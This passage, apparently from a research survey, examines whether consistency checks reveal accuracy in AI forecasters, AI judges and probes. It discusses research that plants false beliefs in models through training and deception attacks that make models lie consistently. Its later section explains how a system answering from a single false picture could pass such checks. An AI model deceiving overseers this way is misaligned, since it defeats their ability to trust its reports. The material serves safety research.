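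If general knowledge were the only reason consistency and accuracy go together, the correlation between them would equal the correlation of knowledge with consistency times the correlation of knowledge with accuracy. That product is at most 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The actual correlations are higher by 0.07 and 0.11, which suggests that consistency carries some information that the test scores don't. But these differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the correlations.

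The test scores are also a rough measure of capability, because the researchers had to use the closest match they could find for each combination of model and prompt. A stronger model can also have a worse Brier score than a weaker one if its training data ended earlier, because it knows less about recent events.

The researchers don't report how strongly knowledge and consistency are correlated, which affects how much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy would remain among equally knowledgeable models. If knowledge and consistency had a correlation of 0.8, controlling for knowledge would reduce the correlation between consistency and accuracy from 0.62 to about 0.36. With 14 forecasters, the true value could then be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.76.

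Public test scores already separate strong models from weak ones, so consistency is most useful for choosing between models with similar scores. If consistent models are more accurate because they are more capable, the correlation would be weaker among models with similar scores, and consistency would be less helpful for choosing between them.

More capable models weren't always more consistent. Paleka and colleagues called o1-mini one of the best reasoning models of the time, but on the news questions the average profit from its contradictions was 0.06, twice GPT-4o-mini's 0.03. GPT-4o-mini failed the negation check less often than o1-mini (43% against 52%) but the conditional check more often (88% against 66%).

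### Correcting a forecaster's contradictions

If contradictions cause errors, removing them should make a forecaster more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their system wrote related questions, asked the model to forecast all of them, including the original, and replaced its forecasts with the prices the trader would have chosen. In the earlier example, a forecast of 0.5 would become 0.4495.

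One round of correction doesn't make a forecaster fully consistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first forecast using the first two answers gives about 0.55, and correcting the second using the last two gives about 0.65, so the two still differ. The researchers therefore repeated the correction on its own output for up to four rounds. For expected evidence, each round used a new related question instead.

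Correcting for all ten rules would take 49 model calls per question, and each further round would multiply that by 49. The researchers estimated that each question would cost about $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four, so they tried only a few corrections, on a cheap model. The table gives the results for the news questions after four rounds.

| Correction | Average violation of the corrected rule, before and after | Average over all ten rules | Brier score |
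|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction made the forecasts more consistent with the rule it targeted. But correcting for negation made them less accurate and more than doubled violations of the conditional rule, from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence improved accuracy slightly. The researchers concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

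The negation result is consistent with the theorem that repair always lowers the total penalty, because the theorem counts the penalty on all the related questions, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original ones. Suppose the original question is whether an event will happen, and the model gives 0.3 to the event and 0.4 to its negation. The corrected forecasts are 0.445 and 0.555. If the event doesn't happen, the total squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but the error on the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.20.

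This weakens the claim that consistency makes a forecaster accurate, but consistency could still be a sign of accuracy. A model may give matching answers about an election's winner and loser because it understands the election well, but forcing a model to give matching answers doesn't add that understanding. Collins and colleagues drew the same distinction for people, between applying the rules of probability to reach an answer and being consistent because one already knows it.

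The table also contains some evidence on the other side. Corrections that lowered violations across all ten rules improved the Brier score, and corrections that raised violations made it worse. After one round, the five versions of the model ranked in the same order on total violations and Brier score. This suggests that consistency across many rules might track accuracy better than consistency on one. But these are five versions of one weak model, three of which have nearly the same overall consistency.

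The gains could also come entirely from averaging rather than from consistency. After four rounds, the paraphrase correction is a weighted average, in log-odds, of the model's answers to five wordings of the question, and averaging several noisy answers usually reduces error. Separating the two effects would require comparing the corrected forecasts with an ordinary average of five answers to the original wording.

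### Giving the same wrong answer in different words

Evidence from general-knowledge questions is less encouraging. According to Paleka and colleagues, *Semantic consistency for assuring reliability of large language models* (Raj and colleagues, 2023) found little or no correlation between accuracy and giving consistent answers to paraphrased questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions.

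Paraphrase consistency may not track accuracy on this kind of question, because a model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it however the question is worded, while an unsure model may give the right answer to one wording and the myth to another. The unsure model would then be less consistent but more accurate. The result doesn't rule out a correlation on questions without such myths. The paraphrase check had a correlation of 0.57 on the forecasting-site questions, but only 0.13 on the news questions.

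### AI judges that give verdicts

Feng and colleagues tested 13 AI judges, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 650 questions. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders. In the easier version, six models of different strengths wrote the answers. In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were more alike.

On the easier version, swapping the answers produced conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and 27.9% for Claude 3 Haiku, the least consistent. On the harder version, the rates ranged from 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

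The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on two sets of questions. The first was part of LLMBar, a separate benchmark where each pair has one correct answer and one that only looks appealing. The rank correlation between error rates on this set and order-swap conflicts on the easier questions was 0.80. The second set was 599 of their own questions that came with reference answers from another benchmark, RewardBench2, and the correlation was 0.89.

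The LLMBar result is the closest equivalent to weighting people by their coherence on other questions, which worked poorly in the human experiments. The results may differ because the AI judges varied more in ability. They included both an 8-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the human judges were all psychology undergraduates. The measured correlation is 0.80, but with only 13 judges, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.94.

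Feng and colleagues also measured how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to form a consistent ranking. This measure gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.88, but these are mostly not separate confirmation, because any pair whose verdicts conflict when the order is swapped needs at least one change. In the easier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had conflicts on 7.2% of the 15 pairs, an average of 1.08 pairs per question, and needed an average of 1.09 changes. For all 13 judges, in both versions, order-swap conflicts account for nearly all the changes, and circular preferences add at most about 12%.

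### Why some correlation is guaranteed

Order-swap conflicts and errors are linked partly by arithmetic. If the answers have a true ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the minimum number of changes needed to make its verdicts consistent. On the harder questions, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts needed an average of 8.87 changes out of 30, so on that assumption at least about 30% of them were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's needed 4.08, so at least about 14% were wrong.

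Suppose a judge makes errors at random, independently in each order, and never declares a tie. If it is wrong 10% of the time, its verdicts will conflict on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, and if it is wrong 20% of the time, they will conflict on 32%, so order-swap conflicts measure its accuracy very well. But if another judge is wrong 20% of the time because it always prefers the longer answer, its verdicts never conflict. The high correlations therefore suggest that the less accurate judges in this group made many errors that depended on the order of the answers.

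Some accuracy measures strengthen the connection between consistency and accuracy further. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses "consistent accuracy", which counts a judge as correct on a pair only if it chooses the better answer in both orders. A judge with conflicting verdicts on 30% of pairs therefore can't score more than 70%. A study that correlated these scores with order-swap consistency would be comparing two measures that partly overlap.

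### Different checks, different rankings

Judges' consistency rankings depend on which kind of consistency researchers test. Feng and colleagues also asked the judges to score each answer separately, then checked whether the scores agreed with the verdicts from direct comparisons. On the easier questions, GPT-5-Chat ranked first of the 13 judges on this test but seventh on order-swap consistency. GPT-4o-mini ranked second and eleventh, respectively. The rank correlation between the two orderings, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.34.

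GPT-4o's results in other studies vary as much. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study of judges that compare research ideas, GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent after an order swap only 45.0% of the time, compared with 70.6% to 92.5% for ten other judges. But *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, found that GPT-4o formed circular preferences in only 4.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but GPT-4o would rank last for consistency in the first study and first in the second.

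A judge that always prefers the answer shown first can rank answers consistently but still fail a test that swaps their order. If researchers show it X then Y, Y then Z, and X then Z, it will choose X, Y and X, which ranks X above Y and Y above Z without contradiction. If they swap the order of any pair, it will reverse its choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o tends to favor the earlier answer.

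Many judges sometimes change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight models on answers containing advertising, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and at least 24.4% of the time for every judge. These inconsistencies don't necessarily distort a comparison of the judges' accuracy. *Ideation Arena* ranked its judges by accuracy with the answers in their original order and again with the order swapped, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.942.

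### Steady judges that disagree with people

Giving the same answer when a question is repeated word for word is the easiest consistency test to pass, and passing it is little evidence of accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average ratings of nine people. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, with scores that differed from the human ratings by an average of 27.7 points, compared with 18.6 for Qwen.

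Two judges are too few to establish a general pattern, and a much weaker model, with 124 million parameters, wrote all the answers. The example does show how a judge can be consistent but inaccurate. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average, and a judge can be consistent even if it overrates every answer.

It is also unclear what being wrong means for many verdicts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 AI judges which of two responses was better overall, and to compare them on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail.

 

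Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on these individual comparisons 85.9% of the time. They differed mainly in how much weight they gave each quality. For example, Gemma-3-27B's verdicts gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's priorities were very stable from one half of the data to the other, so a consistency check would not have flagged them.

On average, the 21 judges agreed with the reference labels 66.5% of the time. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's individual comparisons but adjusted the weights to fit the labels, agreement rose to 72.0%. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in priorities. Correcting those differences required the labels, which are unavailable where coherence weighting would be most useful.

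The reference labels aren't always reliable. Feng and colleagues gave 50 questions from their test to 20 graduate students, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. These rates are similar to a middling AI judge's on the easier pairs and a good one's on the harder pairs. The researchers use such results to argue against treating human judgments as a gold standard, but their evidence that consistency predicts accuracy relies on benchmarks with human labels.

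### Capability and consistency in judges

Stronger judges tend to be more consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had more circular preferences than GPT-4-Turbo. Its explanation is that the weaker model couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so biases drove its choices. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found the same difference between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Differences in general capability could therefore account for much of the correlation that Feng and colleagues found, since their 13 judges ranged from weak to strong.

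General capability isn't a reliable guide to a judge's agreement with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared the verdicts of five judges with human votes. The two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than the two larger Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet. Agreement was low overall, with a median kappa of 0.217, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If larger models are more consistent but don't agree more with people, favoring consistent judges could move a group's verdicts away from human opinion.

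Comparing a model with itself removes differences in capability between models. Feng and colleagues had judges write a set of criteria for each question before comparing any answers, which reduced order-swap conflicts by 16.1%. They describe this as better performance, but more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that when judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two answers, their verdicts became more accurate, but their preferences also formed cycles more often (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

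## Systems that are coherent and wrong

An AI judge can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, and whether more checks would help depends on why it is wrong. It may have learned a falsehood in ordinary training, which it repeats every time. Someone may have deliberately trained it to repeat a falsehood. Its developers may have rewarded it for consistency instead of accuracy. Or it may have the correct answer but report a different one.

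### Errors that a model repeats every time

A common way to catch a model's mistakes without knowing the answers is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the mistakes this method misses. They recorded language models' most likely answers to trivia and science questions, then drew 15 more answers to each question with some randomness. If the most likely answer was wrong and the 15 others all meant the same thing, they called the mistake a self-consistent error, and they called all other mistakes inconsistent.

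Across nine models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 72 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Repeating a question therefore reveals a smaller share of the mistakes as models improve. Suppose a small model gives varying wrong answers to 30% of questions and a fixed wrong answer to another 10%, while for a large model both figures are 10%. Repeating the questions could reveal three quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the large model's.

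Tan and colleagues then tested several error-detection methods on four models and two question sets. Each score in the table is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy: how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
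| The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| The probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one trained on a second model's activations | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

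Semantic entropy does very badly on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have no variation to measure, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the method may even score correct answers as more likely to be wrong. The definition doesn't force the other methods to do worse, so their lower scores are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect from inside one model.

A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the detection score from 0.825 to 0.845 when it read Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions. But the classifiers have to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

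Asking related questions might expose some of these errors. Suppose a model always gives 1920 as the year an author wrote a novel, but gives 1905 as the year he died. These answers are incoherent, because the probability that he wrote it in 1920 can't exceed the probability that he was alive that year. If the model instead gave a false year of death that was consistent with 1920, the check would miss the error. Tan and colleagues didn't test related questions, so their results don't show how many self-consistent errors such a check would miss.

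### Falsehoods planted by training

Researchers can study how far a falsehood spreads by planting one in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that made false claims, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 falsehoods, they prepared a detailed account of a world where it was true, with supporting background and reasons. They used a language model to turn the account into news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

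They compared this with two other ways of planting a falsehood: putting it in a persuasive prompt and directly editing the model's parameters. They counted a model as believing a claim to the extent that it used the claim in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements. "Belief" here describes what the model does, without assuming anything about what it is like to be a model.

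Their tests of related tasks resemble the companion questions in a consistency check. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The last two questions don't include the baking temperature, but the answers depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

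Training on documents and prompting both carried most falsehoods into all three kinds of task, but direct editing often changed one aspect of a fact and left the rest unchanged. Some falsehoods also affected distantly related topics. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the inverse square law, changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

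Most of the planted claims also survived challenge. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its use of the claim. When Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the invented documents, while models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Allowing Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on.

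Models were less consistent about blatant falsehoods. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Comparing the two answers would reveal the contradiction. Plausible falsehoods conflict with less of what a model has already learned, so a checker has fewer chances to find a contradiction.

The models' internal activations showed a similar difference. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones across subjects. The classifiers recognised most of the planted falsehoods, but failed on all those about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about recent events before that date. Their success on the others doesn't prove that the model disbelieves those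 claims, because the invented documents also differed from ordinary text in style.

None of these tests measured ι, so they don't show how much weight a model with a planted falsehood would receive. They also used isolated facts, and the researchers don't know whether larger systems of connected falsehoods would hold up equally well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that training on documents sometimes fails to plant a belief, especially an implausible one, and that a model may use the claim in some contexts but not others. Related questions could reveal that kind of inconsistency.

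Planting falsehoods in models may also become easier. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model once on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact. The aim is for the model to treat any new claim in its prompt as something it learned in its original training. On some tests, these models came close to models trained separately for each fact. They fell short on others, but their rate of belief kept rising with the number of facts used in training. AI judges often get their instructions and reference material in a prompt. A judge trained to treat such material as fact would apply any mistake in it to related questions too, and its answers could agree perfectly with one another.

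### Searching for truth by consistency alone

Training for consistency can settle on something other than the truth, even though nobody deliberately introduces a falsehood. The clearest case is Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for training probes that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022.

For question i, let $x_i^+$ be the question followed by "yes", $x_i^-$ the question followed by "no", and p the probability that the probe gives to each version. After rescaling the activations so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves give less away, the method trains the probe to make this loss as small as possible:

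$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \Big( \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The squared bracket penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the other term penalises low confidence. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions has a loss of 0.25 per question, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

The formula shows why a probe that detects any yes-or-no feature can have as low a loss as one that detects truth. Let h be 1 when a question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't. For example, h could record whether the text ends with the word "banana". Suppose a probe sets $p(x_i^+) = h$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h$. The bracket becomes h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is zero. Either h or 1 − h is zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it detects only whether the text ends with "banana".

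The method also can't determine which end of its scale means "true", which is an example of the swapped-worlds problem. Burns and colleagues chose whichever direction gave an accuracy above 50%, which requires knowing some of the correct answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* also tested whether training finds such probes. In one experiment, researchers used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of them detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

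A second version was closer to ordinary text. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have registered only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

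In a third experiment, the prompt included no opinion on the text in question. It contained examples in which Alice identified topics correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. A small set of test questions with known answers could therefore miss the problem if none concerned companies.

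The consistency requirement may not have produced the method's early successes. The researchers found that the probes made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores consistency. An earlier analysis by Emmons had found this simpler technique about 97% to 98% as effective, which suggests that much of the success came from pairing each question with "yes" and "no".

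Burns has argued that a model has few truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Critics doubt the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be internally consistent, so more consistency rules might not rule them out.

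### Training on a model's own labels

Later work has had much better results by adding a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a set of examples as true or false without any human labels, and then train the model on them. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each possible set of labels a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

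Here $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other labeled examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to a math problem both labeled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. "Coherence" in the method's name means more than obeying the rules of probability, because it includes how well the labels predict one another.

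The method starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, has the model predict its label from the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape bad starting points.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference between consistency and predictability with four statements. One says that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another says the opposite. The other two do the same for writing correct code and cheating on the code's tests. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set in which honesty and correct code both win scores highest, because the model can most easily predict those labels from each other. The set in which both lose is equally consistent, and it scores lower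 only because of what the model has already learned.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on their own labels and on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Trained on outside labels | Trained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | One person's choice per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
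| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they checked them. They repeated the experiments on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code. They also started the search from labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. A consistency rule alone couldn't have recovered from that start, because a set of labels is usually just as consistent when every answer is reversed.

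The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and Claude 4 Opus scored the assistant's responses. On average, the assistant matched one trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

Logical consistency contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Without it, accuracy on the misconceptions task was only moderately worse, but on the helpfulness task the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most. On the blog task, five human annotators were coherent but not very accurate. They never contradicted themselves about which post in a pair a man had written, but they were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

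*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability the original model assigns to a set of its behaviors. Choosing the most coherent set is like choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by the model's probabilities, which guards against overfitting. The guarantee against overfitting depends on how well the original model approximates the source of the data, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text is the best approximation available. The paper calls the full process semi-supervised because the information comes from the original training, even though the later step uses no labels.

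Coherent labels can also teach a model a point of view, whether or not it is accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the method to opinion surveys and compared its labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones. The coherent labels gave better results on all four datasets, by about eight percentage points on the two survey benchmarks. This supports the idea that coherence conveys one recognisable point of view from a few examples.

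The method failed when the model had no reason to think of the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A coherent set of labels for poem quality existed, but it didn't match the invented person's preferences.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that ordinary benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are, because truth is often the most prominent difference between examples. They built harder datasets and tested several methods on them, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. In place of the method of Wen and colleagues, they used a substitute that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels as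 a guide for the next round. They chose it because earlier work had found its labels about as accurate.

When researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers think the character's agreement is more prominent to the model than the other features. They also used the methods to judge the factual correctness of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but almost all the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

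The same methods were overconfident on questions without a correct answer. On a mix of math solutions and political value judgments, they assigned both about the same confidence. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use label-free methods where they have no answers to check against.

Whether truth is the most prominent feature may also depend on when a model's training stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models labeled examples in which true claims sounded true and false claims sounded false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on claims that sound false but are true, or the reverse, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As training went on, the models switched back and forth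 between following the truth and following what sounded true.

Training for consistency therefore draws on whatever the model has already learned, including its errors. The same limit applied when researchers corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy the negation rule, and the forecasts became less accurate.

### Fitting a posterior to data

LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, has proposed Scientist AI, a system whose coherence would come from its accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describe the system. Its central component, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely statements are, given a fixed body of evidence. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on that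 evidence by Bayes' rule.

Suppose one theory says a coin lands on heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. Both give coherent forecasts, so a coherence check can't choose between them. If ten tosses produce seven heads, that result is 256 times as likely under the first theory. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.996 and forecast heads with a probability of 0.798. This forecast is coherent because it follows from Bayes' rule, but it favours heads because of the tosses.

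*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves, under its assumptions about how the data arise, that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, if its prior probability is above zero. If its prior probability is zero, no amount of data can raise it.

Most written evidence consists of claims that may be false, so the Scientist AI design records a sentence from a web page as "this author claimed X" and treats "X is true" as a separate, unobserved fact that may help explain the claim. For example, if many independent sources report a flood, the simplest explanation is usually that there was a flood. If all the reports copy one unreliable source, the copying may explain them better. The design is meant to stop the Predictor from treating a popular falsehood as established. This mistake probably causes some of the errors that ordinary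 models repeat every time.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations, weighted by how likely each one is. Potash explains that the training objective penalises inconsistencies and that only the posterior optimises it, so a well-trained Predictor gives the same answer either way. Contrast-Consistent Search, however, has a best solution for every yes-or-no feature. The 2025 paper notes one exception for Scientist AI. If a question assumes something impossible, many answers become equally valid, so the designers must avoid contradictory questions.

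Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are scarce or the prior is bad. They haven't yet specified a complete algorithm for turning raw sources into claims and facts. They assume that facts will usually explain the evidence better than imitation of what people write, and they require that nobody has selected the data to mislead. If someone had swapped heads and tails in the record of the ten tosses, the forecast for heads would be 0.202, which is just as coherent as 0.798.

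Passing a consistency check would therefore be only partial evidence that a Scientist AI had worked as intended, though failing one would show that its training hadn't reached the posterior. A failure doesn't support the same conclusion about the frontier models that Potash tested, because their developers didn't train them towards the posterior.

### Misreporting on purpose

A system might also have the right answer and give a different one because someone told it to or because its training rewarded doing so. One reasonable argument is that related questions would expose it, because every false answer has consequences for other answers and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict, and fifty form 1,225. If a lying system has a 2% chance of slipping on each answer, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of answering ten questions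 without a slip, a 36% chance for fifty and a 13% chance for a hundred.

Bengio and colleagues make a related argument for the safety of their Predictor. To help cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions, in ways that fit together. They argue that very few of the Predictors that training could produce would do this by accident, and that training doesn't reward it. An explanation that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should also break the consistency rules and raise the training loss.

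The argument that coordinated deception is rare depends on training the Predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Developers reward many language models for outcomes, including whether people like a response, so its rarity among unrewarded systems is weak evidence about those models. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their Predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, which its explanations would leave out.

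The counterargument is that a capable system doesn't have to invent each false answer separately. It can work out what would follow if one fact were different and answer every question accordingly. Its slips would then not be independent, and in the extreme case it would make none. The planted falsehoods show that language models can extend a false fact to distant questions, although those models were using the claim as true and weren't hiding anything.

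How much a false account has to explain also depends on its subject. A false claim about a well-known company conflicts with the company's financial records, its competitors' statements and news reports, so many questions can test it. But a false claim about what the system itself would do in some future situation conflicts with few facts that anyone can check, so consistency checks are likely to work least well on such claims.

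In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), older models told to deceive gave consistent deceptive follow-up answers about 59% to 88% of the time. That leaves contradictions for a questioner to find, but stronger models may leave fewer. Honest models contradict themselves too, so a contradiction doesn't show that a system is lying.

Another approach is to ask a model whether it lied in its previous answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a classifier that reads a model's internal activations when it answers yes or no. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, had a median of 0.82 across models. Two other wordings of the question scored 0.79. The classifier was set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it flagged honest answers in the test at the same rate, it caught about 65% of the lies.

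Classifiers like this can confuse a falsehood that a model is hiding with one it has adopted. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They ran eight existing lie detectors on the resulting 8,916 human-reviewed answers. Many of the detectors failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

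Such tests also depend on knowing what the model believes, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that planting false beliefs in models and training them to lie could provide better test cases. But researchers would still have to confirm that the model had adopted the planted belief, which is much the same problem as finding out what any other model believes.

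### What consistency checks could catch

The table sets out what the evidence suggests about a judge that is wrong for each of the four reasons.

| Why the judge is wrong | When related questions could expose it | When they probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats a falsehood from ordinary training | The falsehood conflicts with other facts the model has learned | The model has learned a set of falsehoods that fit together |
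| Someone planted a falsehood | The claim contradicts basic knowledge, or the model applies it only in some contexts | The claim is plausible, and the training documents covered its consequences |
| Its training rewarded consistency | The checks use rules that the training didn't reward | The model has settled on one consistent feature or point of view, such as political leaning |
| It misreports on purpose | It invents answers one at a time on a subject with many checkable connections | It answers from a single false picture, or about things nobody else can check |

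A failed consistency check reveals an error, whatever its cause. Passing is weaker evidence of accuracy for stronger models, and weakest for a model whose developers trained it on the same check. Anyone comparing models by consistency should therefore keep some of the rules and questions out of training.

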